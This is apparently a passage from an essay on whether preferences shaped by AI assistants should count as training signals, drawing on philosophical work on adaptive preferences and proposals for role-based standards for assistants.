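X scores higher than Y only if *w* is above 0.375. With *w* at 0.3, X scores 0.51 and Y scores 0.63, so training favours the program that doesn't work. The developer can prevent this by rejecting every failing program before he looks at any ratings. He could also reject any email draft that gives the wrong date, but he would still have to decide what to do about the closing offer.

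### When a shaped preference still counts

Suppose that no outside check is available, and a randomised trial has shown that using the assistant for six months caused the email writer to prefer draft A. Even then, the developer may be wrong to discount her choice. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case, in which people come to want what they can get.

#### The fox and the grapes

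In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after this story, and he calls a desire that has adapted to what is available an adaptive preference. The fox may have talked himself into a false belief about the grapes. But if he stops wanting sweet grapes altogether, he is making no mistake about the world, and he loses nothing by going without them if satisfying wants is all that matters. Elster objects that the fox lost interest only because he thought he couldn't have the grapes, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him.

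The concern does not apply when people choose to change their desires or change them through learning. A Stoic who trains herself to want less has chosen to change, whereas the fox's desire changes, as Elster puts it, "behind his back". Someone who prefers village life after living in both a village and a city has learned by comparing them, so her preference shouldn't reverse just because a city flat becomes available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish learning from mere adaptation to one's surroundings. People can learn more about what they want, or practise an art form until they appreciate it, much as a chess player discovers rewards that only the game offers. Mere adaptation leaves people with new preferences that are no better informed than the old ones.

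By this test, the email writer's liking for the list of dates counts as learning, but her liking for the closing offer is harder to classify. She isn't quite in the fox's position, since she could have typed "Friday is fine, thanks" at any time. Elster holds that necessity can't have shaped a want if the person was free to do otherwise. If she likes the offer only because she has read it so often, the cause is familiarity, which also works without her noticing but doesn't require any option to be unavailable.

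#### Deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people with much harder lives. Sen argued that people who have been poor for a long time often come to terms with it and take pleasure in small things, so their reported satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a part of India without reliable clean water, who seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme raised the subject. Both concluded that we should judge how people are doing by what they can do and be, such as being healthy and educated, as well as by whether they are content.

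An office worker who likes bullet points isn't deprived, but some assistant users have very few alternatives. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains from them. Angela, an American with several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist and advisor. She may be right that it helps her, but her satisfaction may also reflect how little other help she has.

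#### In defence of adapting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who has to give up dancing after an injury and comes to love teaching it hasn't made an error, even though she would never have wanted to teach if she could still dance. For Bruckner, the difference between her case and the fox's depends on how the person judges her own preference.

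Serene Khader, who writes about women's poverty and development, worries that outsiders who call a preference adaptive may treat the person as unable to think for herself. Poor women often accept one harm to avoid a worse one, which can be reasonable. Khader reserves her concern for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably be given up in better ones. Even then, Khader wants outsiders to talk with the woman about what she values rather than simply overrule her.

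On this view, Angela may have made a sensible compromise given the help available to her. A developer who gave her approval less weight because she is lonely would be condescending and could also be wrong about what is good for her.

#### Everything has a cause

The strong reading of practice theory also suggests a more general defence of shaped preferences. Every preference has causes, so if having a cause discredited a preference, none would count. Some clearly do count, so the fact that an assistant caused the email writer's preference doesn't by itself discredit it. Her old preference for one-line replies had causes too, perhaps a first boss who wrote very short emails.

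That argument is sound, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the developer. He supplied the cause of the result, profits from it, and now wants to use it as evidence that his product is good.

Suppose he thinks the assistant's style is equally likely to be better or worse for users than the alternative. Without any habit, a user would approve of it with a probability of 0.8 if it were better and 0.4 if it were worse. By Bayes' rule, one user's approval should raise his confidence that the style is better from 50% to

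$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 67\%$$

Now suppose that six months of use leads half of the people who would otherwise have disapproved to approve instead. The probabilities of approval become 0.9 and 0.7, so the same approval, though just as sincere, raises his confidence only to 0.9/1.6, or about 56%.

A developer's interest in a preference is not enough to discredit it, since a piano teacher also hopes that her pupils will come to love the piano. A cause that nobody profited from would weaken the preference as evidence just as much if it had the same effect. The developer's interest matters because it affects which causes persist. Bosses, parents and colleagues push people's taste in emails in all directions, including away from his product. But a developer who always keeps the version of the assistant that users approve of most will tend to keep whatever wins their approval, even if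 he never intended to influence anyone. His interest is therefore a reason for him to look more closely at how the preference arose.

How much weight the preference deserves also depends on what the developer uses it for. If the email writer asks for closing offers in her own emails, he can respect her wish, as he would if she had picked it up from her mother. But when he uses her click to decide how the assistant writes for everyone, he is treating it as evidence of quality, and that evidence can be weak.

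### Three questions to ask about a preference

Elster's point about freedom suggests asking whether the person had real alternatives when the preference formed. A setting that nobody told her about hardly counts, and neither does writing her own emails if she has lost the skill.

The developer can then bring the alternatives back and see whether the user's preference lasts. A preference that came from learning usually should last, while one that adapted to a lack of options should weaken. The user needs enough time to recover any lost skills. Habits can also persist for a while, so a preference that lasts may still not have come from learning.

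Based on Bruckner's defence, the developer could tell the user how her preference arose and ask whether she endorses it. The explanation would have to include how many such drafts she has read, what newcomers choose and what the developer stands to gain. A "no" is more informative than a "yes", because people readily defend choices they never made, and a user won over by an assistant may also approve of having been won over.

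A developer might answer these questions as follows for the email writer, a programmer who has come to prefer terse answers, and a woman who has grown attached to an AI companion.

| Question | Email writer | Programmer | Companion user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were alternatives available when the preference formed? | Yes, although the assistant rarely offered short replies | Yes, he could ask for an explanation at any time | Few, because she had lost touch with her friends |
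| Does the preference survive their return? | She keeps the list of dates but drops the closing offer | Yes, except when he works in an unfamiliar language | Nobody knows until she has other company |
| Does the person endorse it on learning how it arose? | She endorses the dates but not the offer | Yes | Yes, with reservations |

#### The programmer

The programmer used to read long explanations and now wants only the code and one line of comment. Using the assistant gave him this preference, but it is the easiest of the three to defend. The most reassuring sign is that he wants explanations again when he doesn't know the language, which suggests that his preference follows his needs. The developer should still check whether he notices when the code is wrong, since he might prefer short answers only because he has stopped reading them. If he does notice, his preference deserves full weight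 in deciding how to answer experienced programmers, but it would be a poor guide to what beginners need.

#### The email writer

Her preference for draft A has to be split, because the dates pass and the closing offer fails. She might reply that her career has improved since she started writing this way. Charmaine, a participant in the study by Beacock and colleagues, says that drafting emails and preparing for meetings with AI won her more respect from male colleagues and higher pay. If she is right, she has learned something about what works. But she can't observe the career she would have had without AI, and experienced programmers misjudged a much simpler comparison.

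#### The companion user

The developer can't easily restore this woman's alternatives, because they are other people. Taking the companion away for a month would be a different test, since it would remove an option instead of restoring one, and it could hurt her. Asking her how she regards the attachment may be informative, because people can have doubts about something they rely on. Uli, a German man who used chatbots for emotional support after a medical diagnosis, told the researchers that he might "get stuck" on them.

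Suppose a user understands that the company designed her AI companion to be warm and profits when she returns, and she still says that talking to it is the best part of her evening. The developer then has little justification for taking it away from her, and just as little for using her ratings to make everyone else's assistant warmer. Most other users aren't in her position, and nobody has tested what she would want if she weren't in it.

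### Standards for the role

Asking these questions about every preference would take a lot of work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to stop treating preferences as the target. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, and for a general-purpose assistant they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it already knows what the user wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it takes other people's interests into account.

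Preferences would still be useful as evidence of what the standards require and of how to help a particular person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much current training already works this way, because it relies on judgements of how good something is as an example of its kind.

The proposal lets the developer reject the closing offer without measuring anyone's habits. A good human secretary wouldn't invite a colleague to phone her employer unless the employer had agreed to take the call. An assistant that adds the invitation unasked fails by the same standard, even if the email writer has come to like it.

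Somebody has to set the standards, though, and if the developer does it alone, its interest in the outcome becomes a problem again. It could decide, for example, that a good assistant is one that people use every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system optimised the preferences of all humanity. A company that writes the rules for hundreds of millions of users poses a milder version of the same problem.

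They argue that the people affected should negotiate the standards, with different standards for different systems. In some cases, they would give those with the most at stake more weight, or even a veto. Colleagues who receive AI-assisted emails would then have a say in how assistants write them. If people can't agree, developers could use the standards they would hypothetically agree on. That would be much easier, but it gives a lot of power back to whoever works out what people would have agreed to.

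Negotiators, like the members of any discussion group, may also share a habit that none of them notices. Such a habit is less likely to affect a broad standard, such as not committing the user to anything she hasn't agreed to, than a rule about style, though how raters and models apply the standard may change over time. If a written rule on closing offers changes between versions of the assistant, users and their colleagues can at least see the change and ask for a reason, which they can't do when the same change comes from a gradual shift in millions of clicks.
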